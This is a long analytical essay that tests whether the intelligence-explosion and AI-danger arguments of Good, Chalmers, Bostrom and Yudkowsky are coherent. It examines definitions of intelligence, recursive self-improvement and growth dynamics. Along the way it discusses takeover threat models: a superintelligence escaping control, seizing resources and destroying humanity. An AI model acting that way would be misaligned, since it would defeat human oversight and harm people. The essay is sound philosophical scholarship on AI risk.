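# Does the intelligence-explosion argument rest on incoherent assumptions?

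## The argument and the charges against it

An intelligence explosion is a rise in machine intelligence that speeds up because each generation of machines is better at building the next. This process is called recursive self-improvement, which in the strict sense means that AI systems improve the design of AI systems without human researchers. The expected end point is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Many people who expect an explosion also fear it, because a superintelligent system might escape human control and destroy us. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer, and older writing often calls it "the singularity".

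The idea now has supporters inside the companies that build AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has more than twenty authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

Many critics think the forecast is wrong. Others make the more serious charge that the argument could not be right whatever the facts turned out to be. They say it works only for a machine that is perfectly rational and knows nearly everything, yet is also malicious or foolish. They also say its key terms are circular, change meaning or have no definition. Testing these charges requires writing the argument out step by step, so that critics can identify the step they think fails.

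### Good's passage

In 1951 Alan Turing already expected machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" and eventually take control, according to a timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). The statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly occur at this point.

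The passage that later writers quote comes from a paper by Good, cited sometimes as 1965 and sometimes as 1966. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and would soon leave human intellect far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine "is the last invention that man need ever make", provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

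Quotations of Good's argument tend to omit that condition. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), the best-known philosophical treatment of the argument, ends its quotation just before the condition, and *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022), the most thorough philosophical attack, stops a sentence earlier. According to a Gizmodo article, writers also tend to omit the opening sentence of Good's paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good, who named the intelligence explosion, treated control as a further question, which the growth of intelligence does not answer either way.

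The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but complained that he "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

### Chalmers's three steps

Good's reasoning takes up a few sentences. Chalmers turned it into premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He first fixed three levels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

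1. Absent defeaters, AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So, absent defeaters, the world will have AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is a good deal slower than the word "explosion" suggests. For step 1 Chalmers offers two arguments: the brain is a machine that we could eventually emulate, and blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate designers should be able to. Step 2 rests on the observation that engineers can usually improve a method once it works at all. (He notes that not every method is like this. Ordinary reproduction makes human-level intelligence, and doing it better does not produce geniuses.)

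Step 3 comes from Good, and Chalmers presents it as a mathematical induction. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the gap in intelligence between them. The crucial premise is that each system AIₙ will, absent defeaters, create a system AIₙ₊₁ that improves on it by at least δ. If δ is a ratio, enough steps will reach any level of intelligence. For example, if each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last and superintelligence requires a hundredfold increase (Chalmers's illustrative figure), 49 generations are enough. The induction depends on the proportionality thesis, the premise that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the steps shrank quickly enough, the sequence would level off.

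Chalmers qualifies his conclusion with the phrase "absent defeaters," and he defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems from exercising a capacity they already have to create intelligent systems. He anticipated that a broader definition, covering anything that prevents a singularity, would make the conclusion nearly trivial. Defeaters under his definition include nuclear war, a shortage of resources, a ban, and a lack of interest on our part or the machines'. He thinks lack of motivation and deliberate prevention are the most likely. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) accepts that the conclusion has content, but argues that the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters, so nobody can use the conclusion as a forecast without also estimating that likelihood.

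Chalmers admits in a footnote that the definition is unclear about a system that lacks the computing power to build its successor. He says that such a system could be classified either as lacking the capacity or as having a capacity that circumstances are blocking, and that the choice hardly matters for his purposes. It matters more in an argument with a critic, because one person can say that scarce chips refute the intelligence-explosion argument and another that they are a defeater and leave the argument intact, even though both may expect exactly the same future.

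### Two arguments, six premises

Chalmers's argument covers only whether superintelligence will arise. He leaves open whether the result would be good or bad, and lists both the end of disease and poverty and the end of the human race as possibilities. The case that superintelligence would be dangerous therefore needs a second argument. The full case is as follows.

The growth argument:

- G1. Machines will match human beings at designing AI systems.
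- G2. Better designers of AI systems will build still better designers.
- G3. The gains compound: they do not shrink away before machines are far beyond the human level.
- Conclusion: machine intelligence will rise, at a quickening pace, to superintelligence.

The danger argument:

- D1. A superintelligence would outmatch humanity, so that in a conflict of goals it would prevail.
- D2. A superintelligence may have any final goal, a final goal being what an agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means.
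- D3. Most final goals, in the hands of so capable an agent, conflict with human survival.
- Conclusion: a superintelligence will probably destroy us, unless its makers manage to give it one of the compatible goals.

G1 is a weaker assumption than Chalmers's first step, since it concerns only skill at AI design, not general human-level intelligence. This makes it close to the current version of the argument. In the summary of the 2026 paper published by GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, the quantity that grows is research labour. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. AI systems can run as many parallel copies, so automating that work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, who would then help build better AI systems. The authors think preliminary evidence suggests that this loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that resist automation,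 and could compress years of AI progress into months or less.

Defenders also draw different conclusions from G1 to G3. Muehlhauser (2012), answering a critic, says that an explosion in his sense requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. This definition does not require the pace to keep rising. Chalmers's numbered conclusion does not mention acceleration either; he gets the speed from an extra premise, that later systems will run on much faster hardware than our brains. Thorstad, by contrast, takes the singularity hypothesis to claim a sustained period of accelerating growth, ending with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. An objection can refute that version without refuting Muehlhauser's.

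The premises of the danger argument are easiest to find in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. The survey supports D1 with a definition of intelligence. If intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the much more intelligent one will typically win. D2 is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. D3 relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

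The "unless" in the danger conclusion is easy to miss. "It may have any goal" and "most goals are deadly" do not imply that this machine's goal will probably be deadly, because its builders may be able to choose a safe goal, as a cook chooses safe plants for a salad. Reaching "probably" requires the further claim that the builders cannot reliably choose the goal or will not take the trouble. Everitt and colleagues supply half of this claim when they say that beneficial goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter. Whether engineers can build in such goals on purpose is a practical question that D1 to D3 do not answer.

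*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay on an effective-altruism forum, instead reconstructs the argument of Bostrom's book in seven premises. The first four concern the disaster itself: superintelligence is likely within decades to centuries; some superintelligent agent will probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage", so that no power on Earth could stop it; it will seize most of the resources of the accessible universe; and it will use them in ways that clash with human values. In this version, the intelligence explosion is one of the reasons for thinking that a single system could gain such an advantage, not a conclusion of the argument.

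### Each can stand without the other

Even if G1 to G3 are all true, extinction does not follow. Good said in 1959 that whether the explosion led to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Someone who accepts the growth argument can still expect a benign explosion, either by rejecting D2 in the belief that great intelligence brings good values, or by accepting all three danger premises and trusting the engineers.

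If the growth argument fails at G3, and AI improves steadily at the pace human researchers can manage, the danger argument is unaffected. D1 to D3 concern what a superintelligence would do, not how or how quickly it came about, so they would apply equally to one built through forty years of ordinary engineering. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would raise intelligence to the same level on their own. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that those sources were far too slow to do so within centuries, so the two disagreed about timing. Some lesser dangers do not require superintelligence. Everitt and colleagues list social manipulation, new types of warfare and shifts in power among the problems that AGI could cause without a singularity.

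The two arguments are connected in practice. Faster growth makes D1 more plausible, since one system may get far ahead before rivals or regulators react, and it leaves less time to notice and fix a badly chosen goal. But the connection is only probabilistic, and an objection to one argument does not automatically count against the other. For example, showing that self-improvement would stall does not prove that advanced AI is safe.

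### Five ways for an argument to go wrong

"Incoherent" is a popular word among critics of the explosion, and it covers several different complaints.

- An argument is incoherent if its premises contradict each other. *Nobody can open this safe, and the burglar will open it tonight.*
- It is circular if the conclusion is built into a definition or a premise. *By a "winning strategy" I mean one that wins, so my winning strategy is going to win.*
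- It is equivocal if a word changes its sense along the way, so that the premises do not jointly support the conclusion. *Banks hold money, and this river has two banks, so this river holds money.*
- It is underspecified if its terms are too loose for anyone to say what would make it true or false. *The town will soon be much better.*
- It is merely unsupported if it is clear and consistent but nobody has given enough reason to believe it. *The mayor will resign on Friday.*

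The right reply depends on the charge. Evidence cannot resolve a contradiction, so the defender has to give up or weaken a premise. If the charge is circularity, the defender needs an independent definition and must then check that the conclusion still follows. If it is equivocation, the defender must pick one sense of the word and rerun the whole argument with it. A defender accused of vagueness must supply a definition or a measure. Only a dispute over facts, such as whether the mayor will resign on Friday, can be settled simply by finding evidence, and that evidence may show that the critic was wrong.

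Critics often name one of these faults while showing another. Chalmers's reply to 26 commentaries on his paper includes examples. The AI researcher Drew McDermott called the argument unsound because a series of ever-smaller increases will reach a limit. But Chalmers had stipulated a minimum step δ, so the increases in his argument cannot keep shrinking. McDermott had instead given a reason to doubt that systems would keep improving by that minimum, which is a factual doubt about G3. Selmer Bringsjord offered an apparent proof that ordinary AI can never lead to AI++, because ordinary computers can never create machines of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that this equates intelligence with computational class, although mice, apes and Einstein might all fall within one class. If he is right, the proof depends on a special sense of "intelligence". Chalmers counted seven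 of the commentators as wholehearted sceptics and thought only three of them had engaged with his arguments in detail.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, complained that Chalmers consistently refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk, though Chalmers's published paper defines them by how intelligent a system is. The 2018 essay on Bostrom says that his book uses "intelligence" in three senses and that no single one makes the whole case plausible. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, but argues that the growth assumptions are unsupported. Everitt and colleagues cite critics of the assumption that an advanced AI would be a rational agent, and they themselves point out that standard probability theory assumes that an agent knows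 every logical consequence of its beliefs.

The table below matches the main charges to the numbered premises. The middle column gives the alleged fault, which may not be the actual one.

| Charge | Fault alleged | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| "Intelligence" has no definition or measure clear enough to say what would be rising | Underspecified | G1, G2, G3 |
| "Intelligence" means every human ability in one premise and skill at reaching goals in another | Equivocal | G2, D1, D2 |
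| A "more intelligent" machine is a better designer only because the definition makes it one | Circular | G2 |
| The gains from self-improvement would shrink or stall | Unsupported | G3 |
| The predicted behaviour requires a perfectly rational agent, which no real machine could be | Incoherent | D3 |
| To be sure of beating us a machine would have to know nearly everything, which no finite machine could | Incoherent | D1 |
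| A mind able to outwit humanity would see that its own goal was worthless | Incoherent | D1 with D2 |
| To destroy us a machine would have to be malicious, or too stupid to grasp what its makers meant | Incoherent | D1 with D3 |

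## What "intelligence" means in the argument

Good's argument rests on the claim that being more intelligent makes a machine better at designing machines. Some critics think this claim is empty, because they take intelligence to mean only the ability to succeed. Others think "more intelligent" has no clear meaning, because nobody has said what the comparison measures.

### Success by definition

If "intelligence" means the ability to achieve goals, then "a more intelligent machine will be better at achieving its goals" is true by definition, just like "a faster runner takes less time". No observation could count against it, so it predicts nothing. Molière mocked doctors for this kind of reasoning by having one explain that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". Good's wording is open to this objection because he defines an ultraintelligent machine in a way that makes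 it a superior designer.

This does not make the whole argument circular, because Good's definition leaves open whether such a machine can exist, how much better at design it would be, and whether its successors would improve by as much again. But the definition can be misused as evidence. Someone might call a system highly intelligent because it does well on mathematics and coding problems, then conclude that it could outmanoeuvre a government because intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. This applies a label based on one set of tasks to a different set.

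The most careful version of this definition comes from the AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They compared definitions by psychologists and AI researchers (some 70 of them, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011)) and condensed them into the definition that Everitt and colleagues later used: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula:

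Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with one term for every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and produces the next action.
- μ is an environment, which receives actions and sends back observations and a reward. The reward is a number that shows how well the agent is doing. A chess match can be an environment, and so can a game of guessing coin tosses.
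- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. It measures complexity, and each extra bit halves the weight of that environment. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.

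The result, Υ (a capital upsilon), is the agent's "universal intelligence". It is a weighted sum of the agent's scores on infinitely many tasks, with the simplest tasks given the most weight.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and the program can do nothing useful in the others. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude learner, which only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, would score higher. AIXI scores highest, but it is a theoretical agent that no computer could run, because it considers every computable environment and every possible future. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because K is not computable, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes the measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

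The circularity charge applies to this definition only where Υ is used to explain an agent's success. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the "effect" of capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning, and they do not specify which capacities an agent must have. Υ therefore summarizes success but cannot explain it, just as a team's position in the league table does not explain why it wins matches. The claim that agents with a higher Υ collect more reward on weighted average only restates the formula.

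But the intelligence-explosion argument concerns success in particular environments, and a high score on the formula doesn't guarantee that. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, except in the thirteenth round, when the man intends to shoot anyone who says "Yes". An intelligent player will have learned to say "Yes" by then, but a dim player who never noticed the pattern might say "No" and survive.

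AI research is an extreme case of the same gap. Suppose the shortest description of an AI laboratory, treated as an environment, were only 1,000 bits long (the real figure would surely be far larger). Its weight in the total would be about one in 10^301. An agent could go from very bad to very good at AI research with almost no change in its Υ, and an agent with a higher Υ than ours could be a worse AI researcher. On this definition, the step from "more intelligent" to "better designer" is a factual claim, not a circular one, and the definition does not support it. Everitt and colleagues use this definition to defend D1, but it does not support D1 either, because an agent with a high average over all computable environments could still lose a conflict on Earth.

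Psychologists have a better way to avoid this circularity. They measure intelligence with one set of tests and then check whether the scores predict something else, such as later academic performance. Charles Spearman found that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, and he named the shared factor *g*, for general intelligence. This could have turned out to be false, so "more intelligent people do better at tasks nobody has tested them on" is a real prediction, but it is a prediction about people. Legg and Hutter point out that when we give someone an IQ test, we assume the person is not simply a collection of algorithms for answering common IQ questions. A computer might be just that, and it could then get a respectable score while being nearly useless at anything else.

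### One scale or many

If abilities that go together in people don't go together in machines, there may be no single quantity for an intelligence explosion to increase. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that we are now "in the singularity". In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, University of Sydney professors Riemer and Peter (2026) replied that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They say AI vastly exceeds us at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, so the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute".

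The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the scientist Gary Marcus on the executives who announce the singularity: "none of them has actually defined what they mean". That is a fair criticism of the announcements, but Good and Chalmers did define their terms.

Part of Riemer and Peter's case is that humans have bodies and needs, learn continuously by acting in the world, and get their goals from their situation as creatures who must eat, sleep and belong. Chalmers had already set aside objections of this kind by defining intelligence, for his purposes, in terms of behaviour alone. He says that systems that produce apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they are truly intelligent.

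The unevenness of machine ability is harder to set aside, because it shows up in behaviour. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject linear models of intelligence for this reason. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", an unfamiliar, non-human pattern of abilities that are superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others.

Even without a single scale of intelligence, "more intelligent" has a clear meaning when one system is better than another at everything. Good's and Bostrom's definitions both require roughly this, so a superintelligence would rank above humans on virtually every scale, however many there are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's thesis gives a reason to doubt that such a system will arrive soon, but it does not make the idea meaningless.

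The lack of a scale does more harm to G3, the premise that the gains do not shrink away, because nobody can say that a gain has shrunk without a unit to measure it in. Legg and Hutter's formula supplies a unit, but another choice of scoring table would give another unit. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and a change of 10 bits multiplies an environment's weight by 1,024. (Legg and Hutter expect the difference between reasonable languages to be small.)

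Chalmers concedes a related problem. If his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure. Suppose three successive machines score 100, 110 and 121, so that each is 10% better than the one before. On a logarithmic scale, the same machines score about 2.00, 2.04 and 2.08, and the percentage gains shrink. Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that agree well enough with our intuitive judgements of intelligence, which is reasonable but makes the argument rely heavily on those judgements.

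It seems better to count something with its own units, such as the hours a research task takes or the number of researchers a system can replace. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which tries to turn Good's idea into a question about returns on investment, recommends reasoning about forms of growth that relate more directly to observable quantities. Economists who study the question do this when they estimate returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

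### Intelligence and techne

Another objection is that the argument credits intelligence with achievements that depend on something else. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of things such as technological artefacts. Human intelligence has not changed much over historical time, but human techne has improved considerably. A Roman engineer, for example, may have been as intelligent as a modern one, but only the modern engineer can put a satellite into orbit.

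If that is right, humanity's power over the planet does not show what raw intelligence can do. The growth argument would also have to be about techne, not just intelligence. Designing AI systems is a form of techne because it takes chips, code, data and other people's published results as well as intelligence, and a cleverer designer improves only one of those inputs.

Techne varies more between individuals than intelligence does. To Jebari and Lundborg, this also suggests that if machine techne were to surpass human techne, the transition would be prolonged and human organisations could keep control. Presumably they think a machine would pass the people with the least techne long before those with the most. But a machine that improved fast enough would cross even a wide human range quickly, and the variation between people cannot show how fast machines will improve.

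Yudkowsky starts from much the same history and draws the opposite conclusion. He notes that agriculture, science and computers all brought gains without letting humans enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the algorithms their neurons run. An AI could use its gains to make all three kinds of improvement to itself, so he expects its growth to be much steeper than ours. In Jebari and Lundborg's terms, techne has grown through human history while intelligence stayed fixed, but in an AI both could grow together.

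I think this reply is good as far as it goes, but it does not remove the dependence on tools.

An AI that rewrites its own algorithms still runs on chips that someone has to make. Yudkowsky allows for this by counting it as self-improvement when an AI builds a better chip factory or earns money to buy more server time. So his disagreement with Jebari and Lundborg is mostly about how quickly the tools can improve.

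### A proof that designers outrank their products

Alexander (2019), in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, uses a definition of intelligence to argue against an intelligence explosion. He proves that, on his measure, an agent that knows certain things about another must be more intelligent than it, and argues that designers would normally know these things about the agents they design.

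His agents do nothing but know things. He imagines each one alone in an empty room, with unlimited time to list the facts it knows. It knows only truths, it draws every logical consequence of what it knows, and a computer program could produce its list.

Alexander grades these agents by the ordinals they can name. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, and is followed by ω+1, ω+2 and, much later, ω² and beyond. Computer programs can serve as names for ordinals. A program that prints nothing names 0. A program that prints only names of ordinals names the smallest ordinal larger than all of those, so a program that prints the name of 0 names 1, and a program that prints the names of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on forever names ω. Adding one to a finite number never gives ω, so reaching it takes a leap of generalisation, and Alexander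 conjectures that each higher leap takes strictly more intelligence. He defines an agent's intelligence level as the smallest ordinal larger than every ordinal named by a program that the agent knows to name an ordinal.

Ordinals go up without end, but every descending sequence of them is finite. For example, the first step down from ω has to land on a finite number. If that number is a million, at most a million steps remain.

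Now take a designer A and its product B. In Alexander's terms, A "totally endorses" B if A knows B's code and also knows that B is truthful. The proof then runs:

1. A knows B's code, so A knows a program that prints every ordinal name that B knows.
2. A knows that B is truthful, so A knows that everything this program prints really is the name of an ordinal.
3. A knows the general rule that a program which prints only names of ordinals is itself the name of an ordinal.
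4. So A knows a name for an ordinal larger than every ordinal B can name, and A's level is higher than B's.

If designers always know the code and the truthfulness of what they build, each generation is less intelligent than the last, and the chain must end. For readers who reject his measure, Alexander adds a corollary that no infinite sequence of agents exists in which each totally endorses the next. He thinks this also seems to disprove the explosion, or at least severely limit it.

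The corollary is much weaker than that. It rules out endless chains but does not limit how long a finite chain can be, and 49 generations were enough in the example based on Chalmers's figures. The theorem is the real threat to the explosion, and it depends on the measure and on some strong idealisations.

The most important assumption is that A draws every consequence of what it knows, so once it has B's code, it knows everything B will ever work out. Real designers don't know this about their products. Yudkowsky observes that Deep Blue's programmers could predict that it would win but not which moves it would make, and that if they had known its moves, they would have been at least as good at chess themselves. The eternity in the empty room also matters, because it means that a product doesn't count as more intelligent for thinking a million times faster than its designer. Finally, A must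 *know* that B is truthful, and a designer doesn't know this just because it has tested its product and found no mistakes.

Alexander considers the objection that B will keep learning after A has built it. He replies that at any moment B will have made only finitely many observations, so we could tell A what they were before comparing the two. But A did not have those observations when it built B, so the comparison is no longer between B and the A that built it.

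Alexander also describes a way around the theorem. Two systems, S and T, could write a child system together, each keeping its part of the code secret from the other. Neither would know all the code, so neither would totally endorse the child, and the child could be more intelligent than both. Alexander compares this to the Knight-Darwin Law in biology, which holds that no infinite chain of organisms can reproduce asexually at every step. Real engineering projects could easily avoid the theorem's limit in this way, since large teams routinely build software that no single member knows in full. A critic could treat the team as one designer with pooled knowledge. The theorem might then apply to the team, but only if that designer also drew every consequence of what its members knew.

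Yudkowsky had objected to proofs of this type six years earlier. He criticized, for example, a definition of self-improvement as an increase in an isolated program's complexity, which can grow only logarithmically with time. He replied that "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality". If a computer works on its own code for a week and then solves a major scientific problem, any definition by which it has not improved is wrong. The same reply works against Alexander, because a machine could name smaller ordinals than its designers and still do their research faster and better than they can.

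### Pointing at examples

Yudkowsky himself puts off defining "intelligence". He compares the problem to that of early scientists asking why fire is hot. If they define fire as "the release of phlogiston" (a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off), they build a mistaken theory into the question. He thinks it wiser to point at the bright orange stuff coming out of the sticks and investigate.

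He does define intelligence, as "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference, in many fields, without using much computation. But he made this definition for other purposes and doubts that it suits the intelligence-explosion argument. There he prefers to describe intelligence by example, as whatever comes out of brains and lets people play chess, price bonds, persuade others to buy the bonds, invent guns, and work out gravity from lights in the sky.

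This avoids the circularity, because it lists particular feats instead of appealing to success in general. But defining a word by pointing to examples works only if the examples have something in common. Examples of fire did, since fire turned out to be one process, but the word "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals. Deep Blue showed that a machine can have one ability on Yudkowsky's list without the others, since it could play chess, the first item, and do nothing else. The abilities on the list occur together in people, and whether they will occur together in machines is part of what the critics dispute.

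### Replacing the word

Chalmers takes the opposite course and removes "intelligence" from the argument. In its place he puts two capacities. G is a capacity that amplifies itself: systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at making systems with more of it. H is some other capacity that we care about and that rises when G rises far enough. For example, G could be programming ability and H some specific kind of reasoning. The argument then has two premises:

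- G amplifies itself, starting from us.
- A large enough increase in G will produce any given level of H.

It follows that, absent defeaters, both G and H will rise far above human levels. The first premise supports the same induction as in his original argument, with G replacing intelligence: if the first system is 10% better at programming than its human makers, each later generation can also improve by at least 10%. The link between G and H can be much looser. If H rises a hundredfold only when G rises a thousandfold, that rise in H takes 73 generations at 10% each.

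Chalmers claims that programming ability may well be self-amplifying. He does not define it that way, so the claim could be false. A critic might still see the same circularity here, because it follows almost automatically that a self-amplifying capacity will amplify itself. But replacing G with a named skill gives researchers a claim they can investigate, which "intelligence" did not. Chan and colleagues do something similar when they make research labour the quantity that grows.

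Growth in a self-amplifying capacity does not automatically increase other capacities. Chalmers lists some we might care about, including doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world, bringing about world peace and being happy. Most of these do not amplify themselves, so they would explode only if they correlated with a capacity that did. He calls the lack of such a correlation a "correlation obstacle".

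### A machine that is good only at AI research

A system could design AI systems better than any human team and be poor at everything else. It could not negotiate, run a chemistry laboratory or tell a good legal argument from a bad one. Legg and Hutter's formula would give it a very low score, for the same reason that Deep Blue gets one. It would not count as intelligent by Yudkowsky's list either, since it could do none of the things on it. Yet it could start the process Good described. Yudkowsky can accept this, since he says that it hardly matters whether we call a sufficiently powerful system intelligent, and his working idea of self-improvement includes an AI that writes an entirely new AI. But then the growth argument does not depend on his list of examples.

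Chalmers's version of the argument covers this case. Skill at AI research is G, and it explodes if it amplifies itself. The effect on the world depends on H. If each generation is better only at designing designers, only that skill explodes, and the danger argument does not apply, because D1 requires a system that can outmatch humanity in a conflict.

Chalmers widens the result by noting that G need not correlate with H itself, only with the capacity to create systems that have H. A designer with no talent for chemistry might still build an excellent chemist, as the programmers of Deep Blue built a better chess player than themselves. This is plausible where success is easy to check, as in chess, where every game has a final result and a computer can play millions of games. It is less plausible for negotiation or political judgement, where a designer that cannot recognise good work needs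 someone or something else to judge it.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, rejects the inference that automating AI research would lead to superintelligence in all domains, which he describes as almost the default story of AI progress. His title alludes to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A narrow AI research system would face this problem because it would have to rely on test scores in every field it did not understand. The AI systems it built might improve at the tests much faster than at the work the tests were meant to measure.

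So the growth argument doesn't need the word "intelligence", but connecting it to the danger argument requires the further factual premise that skill at AI research brings with it, directly or through the systems it produces, the abilities that matter in a conflict with humanity. A writer who calls the end point of the growth argument "superintelligence" and then gives it every ability in Bostrom's definition assumes that premise without stating it. Chalmers leaves open how strongly such capacities are correlated, though he suspects that enough of them would rise together to make the explosion interesting.

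## Whether self-improvement would speed itself up

If the thing that grows is skill at AI research, G3 is the premise that gains in this skill do not become negligible before machines are far beyond the human level. Good thought the explosion was unquestionable, but Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may not happen if ideas become harder to find or a necessary input runs short.

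Feedback alone is little evidence that self-improvement would speed itself up. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades without causing an intelligence explosion. Growth speeds up only if each improvement brings the next one sooner, and that depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

### How hard the next improvement will be

Chalmers has worded the proportionality thesis in two ways. In the 2010 wording, a designer's ability rises in proportion to its intelligence. In 2012, as Yudkowsky quotes him, he wrote that a gain of δ in a designer's intelligence yields a gain of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The later wording is stronger. A designer may be 10% more able than its predecessor but face a problem that is 15% harder, because the predecessor already made the easy improvements. Its product may then be less than 10% better,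 even though its ability rose in proportion to its intelligence. Chalmers's induction needs the later wording, so it assumes that designers improve at least as fast as the problem gets harder.

Neither wording mentions time. If every generation is 10% better than the last and takes a year to build, intelligence grows by a steady 10% a year. That rate rises only if later generations take less time to build.

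Chalmers supports the thesis only briefly, by comparing Turing with an average person. He thinks a fairly small difference in design capacity explains why Turing could design a computer while the average person could design nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also thinks Chalmers conflates intelligence with design skill, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing computers. Both points are fair, and they leave the thesis without much support, but they don't show that it is false.

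Bostrom puts the difficulty into a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Once a system does its own design work, optimisation power rises with its intelligence, I. If the two rise in proportion, the outcome depends entirely on recalcitrance:

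- If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially and doubles at regular intervals.
- If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, it halves whenever intelligence doubles. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.
- If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and intelligence grows by the same fixed amount every year.

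Bostrom uses the 1/I assumption to get an explosion. In his example, by Thorstad's account, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. The case of rising recalcitrance comes from Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, who says that it would mean no explosion and much less risk of catastrophe. (Benthall writes that Bostrom does not mention this possibility. According to Thorstad, though, Bostrom concedes that improvements to brain emulations may soon meet diminishing returns.)

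One of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance is that a system could improve quickly by absorbing a large body of knowledge, such as the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad answers that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited progress with it. But no person has read all of it, and a reader who had might see connections that nobody else has seen. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might produce superintelligence in a single leap. Thorstad's reply here is more convincing: he says the suggestion merely restates the hope of an explosion.

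Yudkowsky calls the same issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further thinking an AI gains when it uses its extra thinking to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms. He illustrates this with the nuclear reactor that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. With k below 1, a chain reaction dies away. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron count took two minutes to double because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had brought k to 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI's return is similarly prompt when it rewrites its own software and delayed when it has to wait for a new chip factory.

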